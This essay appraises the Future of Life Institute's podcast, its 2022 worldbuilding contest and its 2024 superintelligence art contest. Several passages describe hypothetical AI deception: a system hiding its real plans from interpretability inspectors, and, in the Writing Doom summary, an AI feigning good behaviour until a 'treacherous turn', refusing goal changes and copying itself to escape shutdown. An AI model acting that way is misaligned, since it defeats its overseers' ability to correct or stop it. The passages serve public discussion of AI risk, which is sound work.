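In 2019 about half of FLI's episodes were about climate change, mostly interviews with scientists. The alignment series was running at the same time. The table shows how much the subjects have changed since then, comparing a run of 11 episodes at the end of 2022, from the Future of Life Institute's archive, with the 15 episodes from the first half of 2026. Each episode is sorted by its main subject, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

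| Main subject | Late 2022 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, including AI in nuclear weapons systems | 3 | 0 |
| The far future, aliens and the pace of change | 4 | 0 |
| AI forecasting, safety and testing | 4 | 5 |
| AI policy and regulation | 0 | 3 |
| AI companions, children and family | 0 | 3 |
| Jobs and the economy | 0 | 1 |
| Uses of AI in medicine and reasoning | 0 | 3 |

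Guests in 2022 included the economist Robin Hanson, who explained when humanity might meet aliens, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who discussed the limits of physics. Every episode in the 2026 sample was about AI. Three dealt with chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, or with the effect of AI on children and families. In one, Michael Toscano argued that governments should hold technology accountable to families.

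The change was gradual. Nuclear war still came up several times in the first half of 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's episode notes, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, discussed climate change and other topics that July. But 19 of that year's 24 episodes were already mainly about AI.

The guests have changed as well. All five people in the 2022 sample were researchers. In 2026, only three of the 15 episodes featured independent researchers, while seven featured people from groups that campaign, advise on policy or train newcomers to AI safety. Of the rest, three featured FLI's own staff, one a researcher from its sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, and one a specialist from a British government research agency. The interviews used to be mainly about the guests' findings, but are now more often about what guests want governments, companies or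 listeners to do.

This follows the change in FLI's message, and it may also be good tactics, since the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. A parent might listen to an hour on chatbots and teenagers but skip an hour on alignment, though it is unclear whether any such parents have started listening.

### Ben Goertzel on open AGI

Ben Goertzel's May 2025 appearance is a good place to check whether FLI gives its critics a hearing. He runs SingularityNET, which is trying to build AGI on a decentralised network, and he co-edited a book that helped popularise the term "AGI" in the 2000s. He has argued against predictions of AI doom since at least 2010. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk and was a guest on FLI's show in 2024, lists two of Goertzel's essays on the subject, including "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong".

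In the Future of Life Institute's episode *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel expected human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps two or three years sooner, and superintelligence one to three years after that. FLI would find this timetable alarming. Goertzel called himself very optimistic "in my heart", but conceded that a sober analysis left enormous uncertainty.

Docker asked Goertzel whether it makes sense to align AI with human values. He answered that people are not even aligned with themselves. When he visits Africa, he gives money to people he sees suffering in the street, but at home near Seattle he spends it on musical keyboards. People also disagree with one another, so it is unclear whose values an AGI should adopt.

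Docker then challenged Goertzel by suggesting they start with a short list of things that nearly everyone wants: AI should not cause human extinction, and it should not take complete control of humanity. Goertzel replied that even simple rules are ambiguous. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots ordered to keep people from harm don't let them use power tools, and they drug people who are unhappy. He said "extinction" is ambiguous too, because some people would say that brain implants or genetically engineered cells had ended humanity. He compared AI to children, who learn less from rules than from doing things with parents who live by good values. He wanted an AGI whose values would keep changing along with ours, and he didn't think anyone could guarantee the result.

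An obvious reply is that everyone would agree a machine that killed everybody had broken the rule, even if people might argue about brain implants. Docker didn't raise this point and next asked about benchmarks.

He also let Goertzel criticise FLI's chair, Max Tegmark. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had come on the show in 2023 to discuss their paper, want AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Goertzel said he loved the idea but thought it would take too much computing power for now. He had designed a language model that resists one kind of attack, and that protection alone made it about half as fast. Encryption that lets a computer work on data without revealing it would slow things down several hundred times. A country that accepted such slowdowns would fall behind one that did not. Goertzel hoped that the first AGI would work out how to make provable safety efficient,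 which means building the AGI before the safety system is ready, nearly the opposite of what FLI recommends.

Goertzel's own plan was for a group with no wish to control AGI to build it first and make it open and decentralised. He thought this could defuse an arms race between the United States and China, because the open system might be smarter than either country's. Docker had asked what humanity should do, and Goertzel's answer lasted about nine minutes. Docker then thanked him and ended the episode without asking how anyone would switch off a decentralised system that turned out to be dangerous, or pointing out that Goertzel was recommending the kind of system he was building.

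Docker pushed back on other points. He doubted that anybody could have foreseen superhuman machines from the primitive computers of the early 1970s. When Goertzel said that musicians and record labels were holding back AI-generated music, Docker replied that this would not last under market pressure. But he usually challenged a claim once and then moved on. Listeners got a fair and detailed account of a view that FLI rejects, but not much help in deciding whether it was right. Shapira later debated Goertzel on his own show, and a debate is probably a better format for testing the view.

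Other guests have partly disagreed with FLI. Hanson discussed when it would make sense to start worrying about AI safety, and in May 2024 Dan Faggella talked about what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity. In the first half of 2026, however, no guest came from a leading AI company, and none seems to have come on to defend building superintelligence. The disagreements were mostly between people who already wanted more government action. For example, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argued that governments should prepare for very advanced AI without locking in rules too early, which is hard to reconcile with Miotti's call for a global ban.

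### Interviewing the boss

Docker has interviewed Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, at least twice. In March 2025 they discussed Aguirre's essay on why humanity should not build AGI. In its notes to *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), FLI wrote that the essay "explains" how unchecked development will almost inevitably lead to human replacement, where a neutral broadcaster would have written "argues".

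The chapter list suggests that Docker did raise some difficulties. He and Aguirre spent about ten minutes on whether reasoning models undermine compute governance, which means controlling AI by controlling the computing power behind it. This is a serious problem for Aguirre's proposals because a reasoning model improves its answers by doing more computing after training, so a limit on training alone might not contain it. They spent another ten minutes on why alignment would not be enough and nine on disagreement about AI.

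In the second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), Aguirre described four races between AI companies: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. He said these races concentrate power and leave people with less control over their lives. He wanted companies to build tools for particular purposes and keep them under human control, with legal liability for harm, limits on access and international cooperation. The chapters in the institute's description move from the problem to his remedies, and this time none is about disagreement. But the chapter titles are weak evidence of how far Docker challenged him, because a hard question can come up under any heading.

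A better reason for caution is that Aguirre runs the organisation that employs Docker, and few people question their chief executive closely in public. FLI is open about Aguirre's job, so no one should mistake the episode for independent journalism. It is best treated as a long and probably quite clear statement of FLI's position.

Episodes with FLI's staff or founders are becoming more common. They made up two of the 24 episodes in 2024 and three of the first 15 in 2026. FLI also released interviews with Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, both founders and board members, within three weeks of each other in October and November 2026.

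The podcast does more than repeat FLI's official line. In October 2022, Docker interviewed Alan Robock about nuclear winter, two months after FLI had given Robock its award. One chapter of the episode was about scepticism, a subject missing from FLI's August 2022 newsletter.

### What the audience figures show

FLI does not appear to publish download figures for the podcast, so outsiders have to rely on scraps from other companies.

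In autumn 2025, the podcast database Rephonic listed the Future of Life Institute show at 4.8 out of 5 stars, based on 273 ratings. The score shows that some people like the show very much, but it is weak evidence of audience size, because most listeners never rate podcasts and those who dislike one usually just stop listening. Rephonic also listed the show's positions in Apple's technology charts, which ranged from 36th in South Korea to 242nd in the United Kingdom. Chart positions change constantly and only compare a show with its rivals. In a small market, a few hundred new followers might raise a show many places.

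On Castbox, a listening app, the Future of Life Institute podcast had 1,017 subscribers and 41,900 plays in May 2026, or about 157 plays for each of its 267 episodes. This small audience is only part of the total, because larger apps such as Apple Podcasts and Spotify also carry the show.

The hosting site Zencastr showed 4,900 plays for the Goertzel episode nine months after its release. The site does not define a play, which could be a complete listen, a few seconds or an automatic download that nobody opened. The count may also exclude YouTube. Even if each play came from a different person who heard the whole episode, the total would be about 7% of the 70,000 readers FLI claims for its newsletter.

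FLI also posts the episodes on YouTube, where anyone can compare view counts to see which subjects attract the most interest. Only the channel's owner can see how much of a 90-minute interview people watched. The channel's subscriber count is less useful than the view counts because it includes people who came for FLI's films.

A typical episode therefore probably has an audience in the thousands, though it could be several times larger if the show does well on YouTube. Either way, the audience is far smaller than that of *Slaughterbots*.

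### A small audience of experts

A podcast with a small audience can still be successful. A thousand people who finish an 80-minute episode spend as much total time on it as 80,000 people spend on a one-minute clip, and they hear qualifications and counter-arguments that wouldn't fit in the clip. Of the five steps from audience to policy, understanding is where a long interview should have the biggest advantage.

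It may also matter who the thousand people are. *WarGames* affected policy mainly because one viewer was the president. If a few of Docker's listeners write laws, report on technology or choose what to research, they could have more influence than a much larger audience of casual viewers.

Recruitment is probably the most realistic way for this to happen. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and in February 2026 he spent much of his episode on what kinds of people the field needs and how to apply. Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact came on in April to discuss building a workforce to protect people from AI risks. One good researcher who changed career after hearing such an episode might justify a year of the show. MATS and BlueDot Impact could check whether this happens fairly easily, by asking applicants where they first heard about the field.

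Some evidence supports the usual objection that a show like this reaches people who are already convinced. Rephonic lists five podcasts with a similar audience, including Dwarkesh Podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk and Clearer Thinking, all of which appeal to people who already enjoy long discussions of AI or careful reasoning. Their listeners don't all agree with FLI, but they are unlikely to be hearing about AI risk for the first time.

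The guests often come from the same small circle as the host. Docker has appeared on the Foresight Institute podcast, and its hosts, Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers, have both been guests on his. Kidd's episode first ran on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, has also been on FLI's show. Sharing episodes takes little effort and gives a good interview another airing, but many listeners have probably already heard it.

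The reviews on Rephonic are more mixed. One listener in Britain, who works in the industry, was "very fed up" with an episode in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discussed robot factories and other rapid changes. A Canadian who had admired the show for years complained in 2024 that since the change of hosts it had been giving a platform to "fear mongering LessWrong nerds". (LessWrong is a forum where many of the arguments about AI risk first developed.) But a social worker in Cairns, Australia, recommended the podcast to people who are not physicists, philosophers or academics. So at least a few listeners are sceptics or come from well outside the field, though people who write reviews are unusual, and we can't judge the rest of the audience from a handful of them.

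The podcast can still be useful to people who already worry about AI. They may know very little about export controls or how companies test their models, and a volunteer who understands these things will make a better case to a member of Congress. The podcast probably can't change many minds, because few people who think AI risk is nonsense will choose to listen to it for an hour and a half. FLI could learn more by giving new listeners a short survey about what they believed before their first episode, and surveying them again a few months later.

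## The 2022 worldbuilding contest

In January 2022 FLI opened a contest for imagined worlds in which AGI exists and life is good. It borrowed the method from film-makers and novelists, who often work out a setting's history, politics and technology before writing a story. Anthony Aguirre gave the example of *Star Wars*, where faster-than-light travel is easy but AI is apparently very hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. FLI asked entrants to work out the same things for the real world in 2045.

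Contestants had to write several thousand words and make a piece of art or music, which took much more thought than listening to a podcast for an hour or so. The contest was therefore bound to involve fewer people than the podcast.

### Rules, entries and prizes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set the outline of the world in advance. By 2045, AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the world "sector by sector". The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, FLI told entrants that their world had to be plausible and "aspirational", but not necessarily the most probable one.

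An entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to 14 set questions, nearly all with a limit of 250 words
- one original piece of art, video, music or other non-written work, no more than five minutes long

FLI first asked how the world had kept AGI "safe and controlled". It also asked how the world had avoided arms races and wars, and about inequality, human rights, the life expectancy of the richest and poorest, and how people found fulfilment. Together with the timeline, these questions made the contest harder than an ordinary science fiction competition, because contestants had to explain how peace came about and give the year of any treaty behind it, which a novelist can leave out.

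The contest drew 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*. FLI's newsletter overstated this as "hundreds of applications". Judges chose 20 finalists in May, and the public had a month to comment before the judges ranked them.

FLI advertised "$100,000+" in prizes in the launch post and "up to $100,000" elsewhere, but the prizes it listed add up to $70,000 at most. The winner would get $20,000, two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-place entries $2,000 each and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of $2,000 each.

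Aguirre explained the prize formula in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with the contest's manager. Bigger teams won bigger prizes, and a team of five got double what a single entrant would. If every winner had been a team of five, FLI would have paid $140,000, the maximum given in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The $100,000 figure was a fair guess, since the total depended on who won. Oddly, a second-placed team of seven should have received at least as much as the winner, who worked alone.

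### The case for hopeful futures

Aguirre defended the contest by comparing a society to a person. He argued that people who plan for a good career or a happy family do not get exactly what they planned, but they get closer than people with no plan. He thought societies had come to see themselves as passengers, going wherever technology and capitalism took them. He also compared FLI's usual work to parenting. Parents have to imagine their children getting run over, he said, but those who imagine nothing else will miss their children's opportunities.

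Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, added that a good future is harder to imagine than a bad one. A writer can end the world with a single mistake, but a writer describing a world that has survived needs at least a rough answer to every problem that could have destroyed it. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to hold such a contest. Working out the details also helps. Aguirre pointed out that once a character gets into a self-driving car, the writer has to decide who owns it and whether it reports passengers who have been drinking.

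The comparison with a person has a weakness, because a person can choose a career and then pursue it, but no one can choose a future for everybody. Nor can 144 incompatible futures serve as a single goal. Yelizarova accepted that even agreeing on a future would be a "huge, huge challenge", and FLI has said that it does not endorse any of the entries. The contest could still offer a set of options to argue about.

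### To Light, the winning world

Mako Yass, a programmer in Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer", won first prize with *To Light*. In his vision of 2045, drones shaped like doves hand out free sachets of Brightmoss, a living drug that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. A process called tempering moves people's minds into a stronger form than the brain. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some people have left to build enormous structures around the sun. The main remaining problem is that a few people refuse the treatments and die. The others consider these deaths tragic but do not force anyone to accept treatment.

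All of this first requires a safe AGI. In *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the winning entries, Yass explained his method, which he calls "demoncatting", short for "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory". Researchers prepare tools to locate and decode the knowledge stored in an AI system. They then question the system in the form it uses internally, so that it answers as it would answer itself, without detecting that anyone has asked. They might find that it predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. The researchers publish this, and the shock leads governments to form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, a global alliance whose experts build a safe system together.

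The technical half of the plan is ambitious but recognisable, and Yass expects it to become the same project as existing research on what goes on inside AI systems. It would not have to work every time, because one clear result could be enough to cause alarm. But a capable system that expected such a test might keep a harmless set of thoughts for the inspectors to find and hide its real plans elsewhere. Yass also worried about systems built on large language models, as the leading systems of 2026 are, because such models "know how to lie before they know how to care what the truth is".

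The political half is weaker, because a company that found a disturbing answer would have reason to keep quiet, and its rivals would have reason to call the test faulty. When the host, Guillaume Riesen, asked what would make researchers look for bad news in their own systems, Yass replied that none of them wants to die either, then admitted that organisations do not always act on this. He suggested spending a great deal of public money on safety research inside every AI company.

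In August 2026 FLI's newsletter described a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI under the headline "The most urgent warning shot yet". The incident was a small real-world test of whether alarm produces cooperation, and no global alliance has followed. It was much less frightening than a machine that privately predicts human extinction, so Yass could still be right that a bigger shock would produce cooperation, but that shock would have to come before the catastrophe.

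His other protection against an arms race is virtual reality. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, wearing ordinary-looking glasses. People can then meet a stranger abroad as easily as a colleague, and Yass hoped that this would make it difficult for organisations to stay separate. This is hard to believe, because several of the leading AI companies are already within an hour's drive of one another around San Francisco and still compete, even though their employees can easily meet.

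FLI held the contest because it thought people saw too many frightening futures, but in the winning entry, a frightening prediction saves the world. Riesen noticed this and called demoncatting "the ultimate motivating dystopian fiction".

### Core Central, the Cambridge team's world

Seven researchers from CSER and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence together won one of the two second prizes. The other went to *Crossing Points*, a world about involving more kinds of people in designing AI.

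In the Cambridge world, the largest supercomputer ever built lies under Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It runs Core Central, which directs continental and regional "Cores" that handle administration almost everywhere. Most people hardly notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to, and deal instead with Avatars, friendly AI characters that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Future of Life Institute says this system takes the world "beyond" nation states over time.

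A UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, makes sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s mattered even more, because it let humanity take its first steps towards AGI safely.

More money for alignment is the most realistic proposal in either of the two worlds, since governments could provide it without trusting one another. The agency is less reassuring. An AI system created it, and some of its officers are Avatars, who constantly take instructions from the Cores, so the overseers partly work for the system they oversee.

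The arms race is also a problem. Countries would have little left to race for once nearly all of them depended on the same system, but the dangerous period comes earlier, when the United States and China would each have to accept a shared machine instead of building their own. Putting it in unclaimed territory is clever because it would not be on either country's soil, but that does not explain why either would agree to share it. More funding for safety research would not by itself stop them from racing.

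### Upbringing and better government

Other entrants relied less on inspection. Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande, a team of finalists from Nairobi, imagined more than 1,000 AGIs that copy the structure of the human brain. The AGIs organise "digital nations", which many people belong to and anyone can join from anywhere. People raise the AGIs like infants, with constant friendly contact, and they develop something like a human moral sense. Ben Goertzel later compared AI to children in much the same way on FLI's podcast. However, some well-raised people still do terrible things, and an AGI that did so could cause more harm because it could copy itself and think at the speed of a computer.

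Jackson Wagner, another prizewinner, thought that governments had to improve before they could handle AGI. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he explained that governments in his team's world make wiser decisions using prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and "liquid democracy", where voters can lend their votes to people they trust. Other countries copy these reforms because the reformers grow faster. Eventually governments become competent enough to recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan. Of these entries, this one answers the arms-race question most directly, but it depends on political reform, which is slow, keeping ahead of fast-moving technology. The competition for growth that spreads the reforms would also push countries to build AGI sooner.

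Not every finalist imagined AGI under human control. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, imagined a system called TAI that connects directly to nearly every human brain. People do not directly control it, but they trust it because it has declared that "she loves every soul". This world might be pleasant if TAI is sincere, but the people in it seem to have no way to verify that.

### The objection that the rules were inconsistent

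The main criticism appeared in the comments under FLI's launch post, before any prizes were awarded. One reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed at once by a "singularity", a period of change so fast that nobody can predict what comes after it. If so, a world that has had AGI for five years cannot also have the same three powers in an uneasy balance, and no story could both follow the rules and be plausible, as FLI had asked. Another reader liked exploring the future through fiction but thought that stories set in this world would "actively communicate wrong assumptions".

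Aguirre, who was partly responsible for the rules, replied that he wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". He conceded that it was a bit conservative about the power of AGI but argued that a fast leap was not guaranteed. At the time, forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance that the leap would take more than 60 months at about 20%. Aguirre also said that superintelligence need not bring a singularity, and that FLI had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary "one thing at a time". Later contests could try more radical assumptions.

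His one-in-five figure is easily high enough to make a scenario worth exploring, but it also means that the forecasters thought FLI's world would probably not happen, even without taking wars or the balance of power into account.

A third commenter defended the rules with arithmetic. People who expect a gradual "takeoff" often predict that the world economy will double in eight years before it later doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the rate at the time. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, four years remain, and the two-year doubling adds two more. In that scenario, if "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth first reaches 9%, the world has at least six years after AGI before it becomes unrecognisable.

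This works only with a fairly loose definition of AGI, and on the podcast Yelizarova defined it strictly, as AI at least as good as a human at every task. A commenter called Czynski also replied that even gradual growth of this kind would cause massive disruption, including to geopolitics. I think this is the better version of the criticism because it does not depend on a sudden leap. Economic growth of 9% would enrich some countries much faster than others and would probably shift power toward them.

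On 21 January, FLI added a note to the post explaining that the rules were there to make entrants work out how to avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Aguirre agreed on the podcast that there was "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. That is a reasonable answer to entrants, but it helps less with people who only read the stories and might mistake the calm background for a forecast.

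The criticism did have one good effect, since Yass said he entered mainly because he had seen people argue that the requirements were impossible to meet. He thought they had "a really good point", but that their argument had flaws. He also expected AGI to arrive abruptly and far exceed human abilities, and his world is one of the most thoroughly transformed in the contest. Yass shared many of the critics' assumptions and the judges still gave him first prize, so not everyone can have learned the wrong assumptions from the contest.

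### How the rules look in late 2026

The contest's timeline now looks cautious. Its rules required AGI to exist by 2040, but in 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote in its notes to an interview with Aguirre that AI companies were likely to build it soon. Goertzel expected it around 2029. If he is right, people in 2045 will have lived with AGI for about 16 years rather than five, and a still-familiar balance of power will be much harder to explain.

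Events so far give Aguirre some support. Since 2022, AI has advanced extremely fast but in steps, and it has become better than people at some intellectual work while remaining worse at other work. This fits "sector by sector" fairly well. However, the critics were talking about the years after AGI, and nobody can check those claims yet.

The rule about war soon came into question when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, seven weeks before the deadline for entries. Aguirre's own examples of what the rule excluded were a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and a pandemic that killed half of humanity, and by that standard the rule still holds.

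The biggest change is in what Aguirre himself believes. He helped design the contest, which required every entry to include AGI, but in his 2025 essay he argued that humanity should not build it. His later study *Control Inversion*, which FLI now recommends at the bottom of its web page about the contest, argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". That is close to a description of Core Central, which FLI gave second prize. He may have changed his mind as the technology came closer, which would be sensible.

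### What came of FLI's four goals

FLI wanted the contest to make people think more positively, suggest policies, find new collaborators and improve its messages. Some entrants probably became more hopeful. Rapple found building her world uplifting, and Yass said worldbuilding helped people believe they could build "something big and complicated and new". But the entrants were people willing to spend weeks imagining a hopeful future, and FLI does not appear to have surveyed them before and after the contest.

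FLI always meant the results to reach a larger public, partly through the podcast series *Imagine A World*. The series' own listing on the hosting site Zencastr shows 78 plays for the episode about *To Light*, 56 for *Crossing Points* and 33 for *Core Central*. By comparison, the same site showed 4,900 plays for the Goertzel interview. FLI also released the series on its main podcast feed, so the true audience was larger, but the series is unlikely to have changed how the public imagines the future.

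Jones (2022) announced the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, calling it "very much a follow-up initiative". Hollywood, Health & Society, a group that advises screenwriters, ran it with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East. Entrants had to write the pilot of a new series set in an achievable future that most people would like to live in, and explain in the script how the world had got there. FLI was right to go to professionals, because a successful series would have reached more people in an evening than all 20 finalists' worlds combined. But the writers had to invent new worlds rather than adapt the winning ones, and there is no sign that a broadcaster made any of the scripts.

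The 2019 event that FLI had cited as the source of several policy initiatives was the Augmented Intelligence Summit. Aguirre said on the podcast that 40 or 50 people had met there to write stories and play people in the future. They came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does for a client, and don't secretly work for another company. He described more modest results than FLI had, saying that the idea led to two published papers and to "new initiatives that we're thinking about". He doubted that FLI would have thought along those lines without the summit.

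One good idea and two papers are a decent result for a meeting of 50 people, but they fall short of several policy initiatives, though FLI may have had others in mind that Aguirre did not mention. The 2022 contest seems to have produced even less. Yelizarova had told IEEE Spectrum that new institutions in the entries could become "actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world", but FLI has not publicly traced any of its policies to an entry. The summit may have worked better because FLI's own staff did the imagining and could use the idea directly in their work.

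The contest brought FLI into contact with people it would not otherwise have met, such as the team in Nairobi. The top prizewinners were less new to FLI. FLI and CSER already shared a founder, and the Cambridge team included Lara Mani, who would later work with FLI's former communications director. Wagner wrote about the finalists on the forum where FLI had launched the contest. FLI also found new partners in Hollywood, but that partnership did not depend on the entries, because Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky were already speaking at a Hollywood, Health & Society event on 8 June, before the judges had announced a winner.

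FLI had also hoped to use the winning worlds in its own messages. It kept to this plan for a while, and in 2023 Riesen told listeners that warnings are most powerful when "paired with hope". But FLI has since run two contests about the dangers of superintelligence, and because it campaigns against building AGI, it has little use for worlds run by a benevolent one.

### The Future Vision XPRIZE

The Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for optimistic science fiction films, offered $3.5 million in 2026, at least 25 times the most that FLI could have paid under its formula. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation to run large prize competitions, gave a reason that FLI might have given in 2022. He argued that people who see only frightening films about the future have no reason to want to live in it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, Fortune).

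The prize's money and support come largely from technology companies and investors. Google and the talent company Range Media Partners back it through a joint film initiative. XPRIZE (2026) also thanked the software company Salesforce, the investment firm ARK Invest, the games company Xsolla and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. One of the four judges XPRIZE announced was a Google vice president. Google asked for "an optimistic, technology-forward future" and suggested using its own AI film-making tool, Flow. FLI, by contrast, accepts no money from AI companies.

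Entrants had to submit a three-minute film or trailer and a written outline of up to 12 pages, according to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*. They could use AI tools, although Diamandis did not want films that an AI had written and made without a person in charge. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE removed several videos from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final rounds.

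Google announced the winner on 28 September in *The Gifted wins Future Vision XPRIZE* (2026). A film-maker known as Jeff Synthesized beat more than 2,500 other entries and received $100,000, plus $2.5 million to make a full-length film. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), *The Gifted* is about an 11-year-old boy who uses code to recreate his dead mother's voice and character. The result spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone.

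The idea is touching, and a feature film could reach far more people than *Imagine A World* did. But XPRIZE listed no requirement to explain how the good future came about or what kept it safe. Under FLI's 2022 rules, the film-maker would have had to explain, in up to 250 words, how an AI that had spread on its own through a town's networks remained "safe and controlled".

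## The 2024 and 2025 contests on the dangers of superintelligence

FLI had already moved from hopeful themes to warnings when XPRIZE began looking for hopeful films. Its 2024 contest paid artists to explain how superintelligence might threaten humanity, and its 2025 contest paid them to spread Anthony Aguirre's argument that nobody should build it. The 2024 contest produced *Writing Doom*, a short film that has over a million views and is probably the most popular work to come out of any FLI contest.

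### How Superintelligence Imagined worked

FLI accepted entries from 31 May to 31 August 2024. Each had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Entry was free, and people of any age could submit work in any medium that FLI could show online, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). FLI received more than 180 entries.

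FLI had planned to give five prizes of $10,000 each. It was so impressed by British film-maker Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000. FLI featured seven runners-up on its website but gave them no money.

The art publication FAD Magazine's announcement of the contest quoted Aguirre calling art and creative approaches "powerful tools for education". It also described him as a judge, but he was not on the final panel of nine. Only one of the nine, communications director Ben Cumming, worked for FLI. The others included a compliance chief at Google, a publicist who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute. The judging was therefore more independent than for the Future of Life Award, whose winners FLI chooses itself.

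The judges scored entries on three criteria. The most important was how well an entry conveyed the risks of superintelligence, and FLI warned that entries weak on this were "very unlikely to succeed". The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility. The third was accessibility and portability, meaning how easily different kinds of people could enjoy the work in different places and formats. The judges often mentioned artistic quality, though it was not a criterion.

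FLI took the danger largely for granted. It told entrants that people should expect to lose control "by default" if they build agents that outperform humans at everything. It also wrote that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of such a system by 2027, but added in a note that the forecast was for "high-level machine intelligence", which may not be quite the same.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave entrants a reading list with three pieces against the idea that superintelligence is dangerous, including one by the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. It pointed out that their audience might be sceptical and suggested answering some of these arguments. An entrant who found the arguments convincing would have had little chance of winning, but FLI did expect entrants to know them.

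### The argument in Writing Doom

Shepherd's film lasts 27 minutes and takes place almost entirely in one room. The writers of a serious television drama about British intelligence are starting on its sixth season, and the network's executives want the villain to be a superintelligence. Jerry, the head writer, thinks this is silly. Max, a machine learning student hired because fans liked his stories about the show, thinks such a villain would be impossible to defeat, which is a problem for a drama.

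The argument comes out through complaints about the plot. When Jerry says a machine can't want anything, Max answers that Stockfish, a chess program, in effect wants to win. Its makers trained it to increase its chance of winning, and a far cleverer system might increase that chance further by seizing the world's computers and electricity to study more chess. Hospitals would lose power and millions of people would starve, even though the machine had no malice toward them. The writers agree that a chess program is unlikely to do this, but Max says a machine trying to cure cancer could cause the same disaster.

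Someone objects that a very intelligent machine would know what people had meant. Gail, the technology consultant, replies with an example of understanding a goal without sharing it. Our genes "meant" us to have lots of babies, she says, and knowing this doesn't stop anyone from using condoms.

The next suggestion is to watch the machine and turn it off if it misbehaves. Max asks the others to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. A dishonest candidate will behave well while the child is watching. The child may even prefer the dishonest one, because an honest adult would refuse to serve ice cream for dinner every night. AI safety researchers call it a "treacherous turn" when an AI that has been pretending to behave well stops pretending.

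The writers then split into a human team and a machine team and try to find a story in which people can win. The humans ask the machine to let them change its goal, and it refuses. They try to switch it off, but it has already copied itself. They propose cutting off electricity everywhere but can't think how to persuade the whole world to do it. Eventually the producers tell them to "drop the super" and write about ordinary AI. Max suggests moving the story to the present, with heroes who try to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know what they are doing.

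This ending solves the writers' problem and is close to what FLI recommends, although FLI had not asked entrants for a remedy. Shepherd also includes some doubt when Max admits that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that experts disagree about when superintelligence might arrive.

Max gives his weakest answer to Jerry's best objection. Jerry complains that the machine's team keeps winning because Max says the machine is smarter, and he asks how it would kill everyone. Max says he doesn't know, just as he can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that he will lose. That is a good point about prediction, but chess players start with equal pieces, and even the best program loses to a good player if it starts with too few. A superintelligence would start with whatever access people had given it. Max's case therefore depends on the story of the five-year-old, in which the machine hides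 its intentions until it has enough power to win.

### Who watched it and what they thought

In an appeal for funding, *Development time for next film project*, Shepherd (2026) put the film's YouTube views at 1.2 million. If those views were all FLI got for its $70,000, it paid about six cents a view, not counting staff time. It is unclear how many of the views lasted the full 27 minutes. The podcast episode about *To Light*, which won the 2022 contest, had 78 plays on the one site that showed a count.

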